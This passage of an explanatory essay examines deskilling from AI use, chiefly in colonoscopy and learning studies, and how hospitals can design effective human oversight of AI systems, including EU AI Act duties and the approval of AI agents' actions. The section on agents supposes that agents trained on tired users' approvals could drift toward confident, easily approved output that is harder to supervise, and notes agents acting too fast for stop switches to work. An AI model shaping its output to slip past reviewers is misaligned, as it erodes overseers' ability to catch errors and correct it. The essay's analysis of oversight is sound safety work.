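The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel done partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it only on some days. The researchers compared 795 examinations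 done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. It counted examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. The measures differ, so the percentages below are comparable only within each row.

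| Endoscopists | Before AI | Using AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors did not clearly lose or gain skill once they no longer had the AI. The inexperienced group's apparent gain almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination.

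The Polish result could have other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from the waiting list and almost doubled the number of examinations they did. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no record of how long doctors spent looking. Critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* point out that doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, which is hard to explain if they had become less skilled. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as one would expect if chance had raised the earlier figures.

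The Norwegian study doesn't rule out deskilling either, because its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28 per cent to about 23. These doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference between the studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may be temporary. This seems plausible, since three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to forget how to find an adenoma. They may instead have looked less carefully because they had got used to the AI's help. If so, retraining would do little, because they still have the skill but have stopped using it fully.

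Other direct evidence is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only the Polish study.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

*AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as the loss of a skill through disuse. A student nurse who has always worked with AI may never acquire the skill. Hospitals could find this harder to detect than deskilling, because a new nurse has no earlier performance to compare with.

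*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which some adults could use an AI that already had the solutions to a set of fraction problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. They solved 57 per cent of those three, compared with 74 per cent for people who had always worked alone. The true effect is probably smaller, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants could pass that check with the AI's help. A second experiment, with 585 people, corrected this and found a smaller gap, with 71 per cent solved by the AI group and 77 per cent by the others.

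In the second experiment, people who had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had worked without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain the gap. The final problems also came only minutes later, and pay didn't depend on correct answers, so some people may have lost interest once the AI was removed.

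Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject and write an essay, and randomly allowed some to use AI. Those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most AI users asked it to explain things. The few who had it write for them produced better essays at first, but not a week later, when they wrote without it. Students' pay depended on how well they did, which may have encouraged them to use the AI for learning.

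Several other studies found that using AI harmed learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did 48 per cent better during practice but 17 per cent worse in the exam. Software engineers who used AI while learning a new programming library scored 17 per cent lower on a later quiz, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months and found that their homework marks were higher but their exam marks lower after they began using AI. The same paper also cites an experiment that found neither harm nor benefit.

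*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better on their own than those who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in ability could easily account for the result.

Good results with AI are a poor guide to what people can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Their scores with AI had overstated their unaided ability. People may not realise this. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had practised with AI did not reliably outperform the others without it, but they rated their own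 success higher. A nursing school should therefore test students without AI, even if they will use it at work.

### When a lost skill doesn't matter

People can safely lose some skills. If software reliably adds up the early warning score, nurses can get slower at doing it themselves with little harm. A skill is worth keeping if people need it to check the machine or to work when the machine fails. Noticing that a patient looks grey is such a skill, because the patient's colour may be the only sign that a low risk score is wrong.

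New skills can also make up for old ones that weaken. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 Microsoft software developers about what AI let them do. About 37 per cent described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12 per cent described new kinds of work, mostly building and directing AI agents. The developers reported these gains themselves, and the survey didn't test whether they could still find errors in the AI's work. Choudhuri thinks they need that ability, because AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own output.

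The case for letting AI replace lost skill is weaker in colonoscopy. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers about 17,600 examinations, in which doctors found adenomas in 29.5 per cent with AI and 27.3 per cent without it. The additional adenomas were mostly very small, and detection of advanced adenomas did not increase. At the Polish centres, doctors using AI found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced. That difference could be due to chance, but the AI there did not clearly make up for whatever skill the doctors had lost.

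### Which remedies work

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. The 1971 experiment supports regular practice for navigation and diagnosis, which fade faster than control of the aircraft, but it didn't test a practice schedule. In the Polish study, the endoscopists still did 47 per cent of the examinations without AI after it was introduced. If AI caused their detection to fall, working without it almost half the time was not enough to prevent the fall. Practice may need feedback too, since an endoscopist who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out.

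Simulators can give people feedback and let them practise for rare emergencies. But Bainbridge argued that training should teach general strategies rather than specific responses, because nobody can simulate a fault they don't know about. Seven of Casner's pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings during airline training, but they handled the faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures. Cases built from experts' incidents, as in the Cincinnati sepsis project, could offer more variety, but that project didn't test whether its training improved performance or preserved skills that an AI had taken over.

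Requiring physicians to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer did not help them in the heart-sound experiment. It might still preserve skill over months, because it makes people practise on every case, but a single session can't show that.

The best-tested remedy is to have the AI give learners hints instead of answers. Liu and colleagues note that in Bastani's trial, a version of GPT-4 designed to give hints partly prevented the harm to later performance. The students in that trial were learning mathematics, so a hospital would still have to test whether hints help experienced nurses keep a skill.

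To maintain attention, Mitchell and colleagues suggest breaks, rotation and planting known errors in an AI's output to check whether people catch them. They say these measures still need testing. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors could have the same effect unless staff know about the tests and learn afterwards which errors were planted.

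A hospital could test whether scheduled practice maintains nurses' skill by randomly choosing some wards to work one shift a week without AI warnings. A second team would watch the AI during those shifts so that patients are still protected by it. After six months, nurses from all the wards could assess the same simulated patients without AI, including some whose vital signs still look normal.

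## Designing the work of human oversight

Even a skilled nurse can fail to correct an AI's errors if the job leaves no time to look for them or no power to act on them. Human oversight is the task of monitoring an automated system, judging its output and stepping in when it is wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that an organisation must deliberately assign this task to particular people to reduce the risks of using the AI. They call oversight effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a nurse who conscientiously opens every risk score but never catches an error has not provided effective oversight.

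### Five tasks

An overseer has to notice that something may be wrong, judge whether it is, decide whether to intervene, act, and learn from the result. Suppose the AI rates the grey patient as low risk. The nurse would need the following:

| Task | Knowledge | Information | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | What a deteriorating patient looks like, and which patients the AI tends to misjudge | The patient's appearance as well as the score, and the age of the data behind it | Regular visits, even to patients with low scores | Access to every patient and record |
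| Judge | How illness and drugs affect the measurements, and which of them the AI uses | Evidence for and against the score | A few minutes without interruptions | Permission to take extra measurements |
| Decide whether to intervene | The harm from a missed emergency and from a needless call | Who can help, and how soon | Enough to decide before the patient gets worse | Freedom to disagree with the AI without punishment |
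| Act | How to override the AI and whom to call | Confirmation that the override worked | Less than the patient has left | Power to call the rapid response team |
| Learn | How to tell an isolated error from a pattern | What happened to the patient afterwards | Paid time to review cases | A way to get the AI changed or withdrawn |

Weakness at any one task limits how many of the AI's errors a nurse can correct. If the nurse succeeds at each of the first four tasks in nine cases out of ten, and the failures are unrelated, the nurse corrects only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 66 per cent, of the errors. Training the nurse to spot sick patients perfectly would raise this to 73 per cent at most, because the nurse would still fail at the other three tasks as often as before.

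*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar, lists four conditions for effective oversight. The table covers two of them, knowledge of the situation and power to change the outcome. The other two concern the overseer's state of mind. They are control over one's own behaviour, which an exhausted nurse may lack, and the intention to do the job properly.

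How much an overseer needs also depends on the aim of the oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe taking over when the AI fails as the least demanding form, and catching its individual errors as harder. The most demanding aim is for the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone. That requires the person to correct the AI's errors without changing its correct answers, which people in most experiments have not managed.

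### Knowing the patient and knowing the AI

The nurse's knowledge of the domain includes the fact that a beta blocker can hide a fast pulse, but the nurse may not know whether the AI accounts for beta blockers. A nurse who lacks this knowledge of the AI may see a normal pulse and a low score, and assume that the score allows for the drug. The engineer who built the AI may know that it doesn't account for medication but not realise why this matters for a patient who could be bleeding.

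Interviews about past patients mostly bring out knowledge of the domain. To find out what people need to know about a machine, researchers at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and the US Air Force adapted the knowledge audit from applied cognitive task analysis. In the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* by McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), the interviewer first describes the planned system, then asks about the expert's background, the hardest parts of the work and the automation already in use. The interviewer next asks a critical decision question about a real incident, and then carries out the audit.

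MITRE organises the audit's subject matter into ten themes. McDermott, in *Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, explains that the team found them by sorting the published advice on teams of people and machines. Eight concern what a design should contain, so interviews can adapt them to a particular job. For the ward nurse, the questions might be:

| Theme | Possible question for the nurse |
|---|---|
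| Observability | "If the score is low but you're worried, what would you want to know about how the AI reached it?" |
| Predictability | "Which patients would you expect it to get wrong?" |
| Directing attention | "When should it interrupt you, and when shouldn't it?" |
| Exploring the solution space | "What other explanations would you want to compare?" |
| Directability | "What would you need to tell it that isn't in the record?" |
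| Adaptability | "What should it do when a monitor fails or six patients arrive at once?" |
| Common ground | "How would it know that you've already called the doctor?" |
| Calibrated trust | "When has a monitor or score misled you, and how did you find out?" |

The audit takes fairly little time. MITRE (2020) used a modified version to plan an AI that would help army officers test courses of action in war games. The team interviewed six instructors from Army leadership schools, two at a time, in three online sessions of two hours. An interviewer and two note-takers attended each session, so the interviews took 30 person-hours, not counting the analysis.

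However, nurses who have never used the AI can only say what they would need to know about it. The supplier and the hospital have to find the answers by testing it on patients for whom it might fail. After a few months, the hospital could repeat the audit and ask users when the AI had surprised them. The hospital should check their answers against the records, since users may not notice that an AI has got worse, as the heart-sound experiment showed.

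### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will make some of this compulsory for high-risk AI, a category that includes many systems affecting health, safety or fundamental rights. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

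- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it in a safe state.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

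The European Commission's *Article 26* also places duties on the organisation that uses the system. A hospital, for example, would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would have to monitor the AI, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell staff before introducing it at work. If the hospital had reason to think the AI presented a risk as the law defines it, it would have to stop using the AI and inform the supplier and the regulator.

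None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that suppliers need were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws. An AI that predicts emergencies on a ward would probably fall into the later group, as a medical device. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

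The two articles cover most of the five tasks, but they set no minimum time for a review and no share of errors that overseers must catch. In the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes that the Act contains little on technical design and leaves the supplier to choose suitable measures. Her list of open questions includes when oversight counts as effective.

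Physicians in the trial in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice despite their training, which suggests that a supplier's on-screen warning would not be enough to meet the requirement about over-reliance. A hospital would learn more by testing whether its nurses catch errors.

### Who does the overseeing

A human overseer needs time and contacts to do the job, as well as the appointment. In *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems*, Baber, Salmon and Waterson (2026) used cognitive work analysis to determine who should be responsible when an AI schedules road maintenance. They start from the view that an AI cannot bear responsibility, so the organisation has to build human oversight into the work around it.

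They found that the AI belonged higher in the abstraction hierarchy than the tools at the bottom, because it took part in higher-level functions and so influenced the values the whole system served. For example, a schedule that keeps traffic moving might leave a dangerous surface unrepaired for longer, so somebody has to confirm the schedule. Traffic managers could take on maintenance scheduling as an extra duty, or the highway engineers could create a new role for someone to work with the AI. Either way, whoever does this work may have to coordinate with more colleagues than before.

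This kind of analysis can reveal missing jobs before an organisation buys the AI, but it can't show whether the person who confirms the schedule will notice a bad one. A hospital would still have to test that. It could also use the same method to ask who would be accountable for a patient whom the AI had placed last in the queue.

Gaube and colleagues divide the work further by separating the task the AI helps with from the task of overseeing it. In their example, an AI looks for bleeding in brain scans. The doctors who read the scans make the diagnosis with the AI's help. A senior radiologist audits their decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for gradual changes in the AI's performance.

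Oversight can also work at different speeds. One person might correct a single report before it harms a patient, while a developer looks at results over weeks and retrains the AI. A compliance officer might use patients' reports to insist on that retraining. Dividing oversight this way could help with the problem in the heart-sound experiment, because someone who sees all the physicians' results together is more likely to find a pattern. However, the framework came out of discussions among specialists, and Gaube and colleagues illustrate it with examples instead of comparing hospitals that do and don't use it.

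### What the work is like

Overseers who find the job pointless may stop doing it carefully. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had four groups of three people try overseeing an AI. The participants, from psychology and computer science, had 20 minutes to check the AI's grades for 82 exam answers, which left less than 15 seconds for each. They then discussed what they had needed and made paper models of a better screen.

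Many participants had tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They had better experiences when they looked for the errors this AI tended to make or concentrated on borderline grades. They wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution to make, and contact with other overseers and the AI. Faas and colleagues used these wishes and research on what makes jobs satisfying to develop 12 design considerations. People's preferences after 20 minutes are a reasonable starting point for design, but they may not reflect the boredom of oversight, which may take weeks to develop.

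In a later study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months following eight tutors on a university statistics course whose 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to oversee the assistant by reading at least five of its conversations a week and writing comments on how it should have behaved. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

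The tutors had a manageable workload and plenty of freedom in how they did the work. But they found it repetitive, and they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. One said the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", since a tutor's job was to help students. Most didn't feel they were getting better with practice.

In the ninth week, the researchers gave the tutors a screen with five new features and changed the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' comments. Tutors particularly liked a filter for choosing which conversations to read and a page for sharing interesting ones with colleagues. On the questionnaires, all but one tutor reported more mastery of the task than before. But they still doubted that their comments mattered. The researchers had in fact used the comments to change the assistant only once, because the lecturer had wanted to check their quality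 before letting them affect students.

The tutors' own judgements were also inconsistent. One noticed that the same behaviour seemed wrong in one chat and right in another, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can substitute for that decision. If the people in charge don't make it, each overseer has to make it alone in each conversation.

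The study had only eight tutors, who used the new screen for about three weeks, so it can't measure the effect of each feature. It also examined how the work felt, not how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught. Its findings about missing feedback and missing standards are more widely useful, because they identify things any overseer would need and a hospital could easily forget to provide. For example, if a hospital hasn't decided how many needless calls it will accept to catch one more emergency, its nurses can't consistently judge whether the AI is too cautious.

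### Overseeing an AI that triages a whole ward

So far the nurse has dealt with one warning at a time. An AI might instead rank all 30 patients on the ward by urgency, update the ranking every 15 minutes and tell staff whom to visit next. The nurse would then have 120 rankings to check each hour. At 9.8 seconds per check, the keystroke model's estimate for a single suggestion, this would take almost 20 minutes of every hour at the screen.

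The hospital therefore has to decide which checks are worth a nurse's time. It can start from what interviews and observation have shown that nurses need, turn each need into a requirement for the system, and attach a test:

| What the nurse needs | What the system must do | How the hospital tests it |
|---|---|---|
| To see how a patient has changed | Show changes since the nurse's last visit beside the rank | Stop a simulation and ask which patients have got worse |
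| To know what the AI has left out | Mark old data, missing measurements and drugs that could distort the rank | Include patients whose rank is wrong for each of these reasons |
| To keep seeing patients who look safe on paper | Schedule a visit to every patient at least every four hours | Compare the schedule with actual visits |
| To act on a worry that is hard to explain | Let any nurse move a patient to the top without giving a reason | Time the delay between the first worry and the call for help |
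| To find out who was right | Report the outcome of every disagreement to the nurse involved | Ask nurses a month later which patients the AI misjudges |

At five minutes a visit, seeing 30 patients six times a day takes 15 hours of nursing time, so if regular visits are required, the AI will save less work than the hospital may have hoped. Without those visits, though, nurses would see mainly the patients the AI had already picked out, and nobody would notice a patient who looked grey but was at the bottom of the list.

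Regular visits also let the hospital measure the AI's misses. Suppose that on each shift, nurses assess four randomly chosen low-ranked patients before looking at their ranks, and that one low-ranked patient in 50 is deteriorating. The chance of finding at least one on a given shift is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 per cent. A nurse who made all four checks on 15 shifts a month would find an average of 1.2 such patients. If the AI began to miss twice as many, the average would rise to 2.4. But even with no change in the AI, the nurse would find two or more in about one month out of three, and so could infer very little from finding two.

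Nurses across the ward make 360 such checks in a month of 90 shifts. They would expect to find about seven deteriorating patients a month before the change and 14 after it. If nothing had changed, they would find 14 or more in a month less than 2 per cent of the time. Individual nurses can protect the patients they visit, but they can't be expected to detect a gradual decline in the AI, so someone has to add up the results from all the nurses and have the authority to suspend the AI.

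### AI agents and the people who approve their actions

A ranking is a single output, but a person who oversees an AI agent may have to approve many separate steps. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents as developers now build them prevent effective oversight, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has four main steps:

1. Tests before release can't cover everything an agent might do, and people who review only the finished work miss errors, so somebody has to supervise the agent while it runs.
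2. Supervision takes attention, expertise and an up-to-date grasp of what the agent is doing.
3. Agents produce more material than users can follow, and extended use weakens the skills and attention that users need.
4. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to approve, which makes careful supervision harder still.

The claim that agents produce too much output for people to follow is convincing. Mitchell and colleagues cite experienced software developers who treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. But there is little evidence about oversight in ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments use artificial checking tasks, and that much of the other literature is conceptual.

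The evidence does not fully support the claim that supervising AI weakens people's skills. Most of the studies concern people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay or solving fractions, rather than people whose job was to check it. Results for experienced professionals are mixed, as the two colonoscopy studies showed. Overseers who still do part of the work themselves may keep skills that overseers who see only the AI's finished work may well lose.

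Training agents on approvals from tired users could make the agents harder to oversee, though nobody has yet shown that this happens. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a possible feedback loop and suggest checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users tire. The loop is plausible because people tend to prefer agreeable systems. It also depends on how developers choose their training data, and they could give careful reviews more weight than quick ones.

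Agents need supervision while they operate, but that doesn't mean the user has to approve every step. Several of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose reduce the number of approvals. Developers can limit what an agent may do without permission, let software check routine properties, and present related changes together for one review. They can also avoid assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when the output passes review. Organisations could watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, although this would mean monitoring staff, and managers might use the data against them.

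Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that better explanations will solve the problem, arguing that users rarely read explanations closely and that explanations can be wrong. They also dispute the view that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They regard an agent that never fails as unrealistic, partly because different users want conflicting things. Both replies are fair, but neither shows that a busy user is the right person to catch the remaining failures. The argument is strongest against asking one person to approve a long series of steps, and much weaker against oversight in general.

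### When the AI is better than its overseer

If the AI predicts emergencies more accurately than any nurse on the ward, a nurse who looks at the same measurements and disagrees with it will usually be wrong. Second-guessing the AI from the chart would do more harm than good.

Other parts of the nurse's knowledge are still useful. The nurse can notice things at the bedside that are missing from the AI's data. The nurse can also recognise an impossible input. If the record gives an adult's weight as 7 kilograms instead of 70, the nurse can tell that any dose based on it is suspect, even if the nurse couldn't have worked out the correct dose. Staff and patients still have to decide what goals to set for the AI, for instance when a dying patient would prefer comfort to another transfer to intensive care.

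An overseer can sometimes check work that they could not have done themselves. The clearest case is mathematics, where AI can now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. If the AI writes its proof in a formal language, a small program called a proof checker can test every step against fixed rules. The check doesn't require knowing how the proof was found, and fatigue doesn't affect it. People still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind, because the checker would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

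A proof is easy to check because the standard is exact and the proof contains everything the checker needs. A flight route is nearly as easy to check. Finding a short route through heavy traffic is hard, but a separate program can quickly test whether a proposed route stays at least 5 nautical miles from every other aircraft's predicted path. The test can be wrong if those predictions are wrong.

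Much of the ward AI's work is harder to check. A nurse can check an urgent ranking by going to the bedside and looking, but to check a ranking of 24 patients as safe, the nurse would have to examine all 24, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. A nurse also can't check a warning about an emergency that is still 12 hours away.

### Limits, independent checks and institutions

An AI can act too fast for a person to review each action. If the hospital let the AI adjust a drug infusion for each of the 30 patients once a minute, a nurse would have two seconds to review each change. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stop switches and rollbacks, which undo a system's actions, may not work for agents. Although a hospital can undo a schedule change, it can't take back a drug that is already in a patient's blood.

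People can still exercise control by setting limits beforehand, when they have time to think. A pharmacist could fix the highest dose and the largest change the AI may make in an hour, and the pump would enforce both. But the pharmacist can't foresee everything. A dose within the limits could still be wrong for a patient whose kidneys have just failed, so the hospital needs another way to detect such cases.

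*To boldly go where AI must not go alone* proposes building certain human decisions into the process so that nobody can hand them to an AI, however capable it becomes. Its example is text analysis in research, where people would choose the background knowledge, refine the categories and discuss whether the results are valid. On a hospital ward, staff could keep the decision about how many missed emergencies are acceptable.

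Requiring a human step doesn't guarantee human judgement. Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, whose work Faas and colleagues use in the tutor study, distinguish a person whose approval the process requires from one who stands outside the process and can correct it. Someone who routinely approves every output provides no oversight, even if nothing can happen without them. A required step is more likely to work if it comes up rarely and asks people to make a choice rather than confirm one.

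Independent checks can work as fast as the AI. Suppose the AI misses 50 of 1,000 emergencies, and a separate alarm based on vital signs catches 80 per cent of emergencies overall. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, the alarm will catch 40 of the 50. But if most of those 50 patients had normal vital signs, like the man on the beta blocker, it might catch only five. A second AI trained on the same records could miss the same patients as the first. The hospital should measure how many of the AI's misses each check catches, and include some checks that use different information, such as a nurse's visit.

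Other problems need an institution, because no individual has the data or power to solve them. A hospital can compare outcomes across wards, and a regulator can compare hospitals and order a supplier to correct a fault. But institutions are slow, and a hospital that has spent heavily on an AI has a reason to overlook its failures. People who did not buy the AI should therefore decide whether to withdraw it, and they should publish the number of emergencies it missed.

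For some decisions, a hospital may find no useful way to limit the AI, no independent way to check it, and no group that can detect its failures in time. It must then choose between using the AI without effective oversight and not using it. Using it may still be right if a trial with real patients shows that fewer die with the AI. The hospital should then tell patients and staff that it is relying on the trial. It should not name a nurse as the safeguard and then blame that nurse for an error nobody could have caught.
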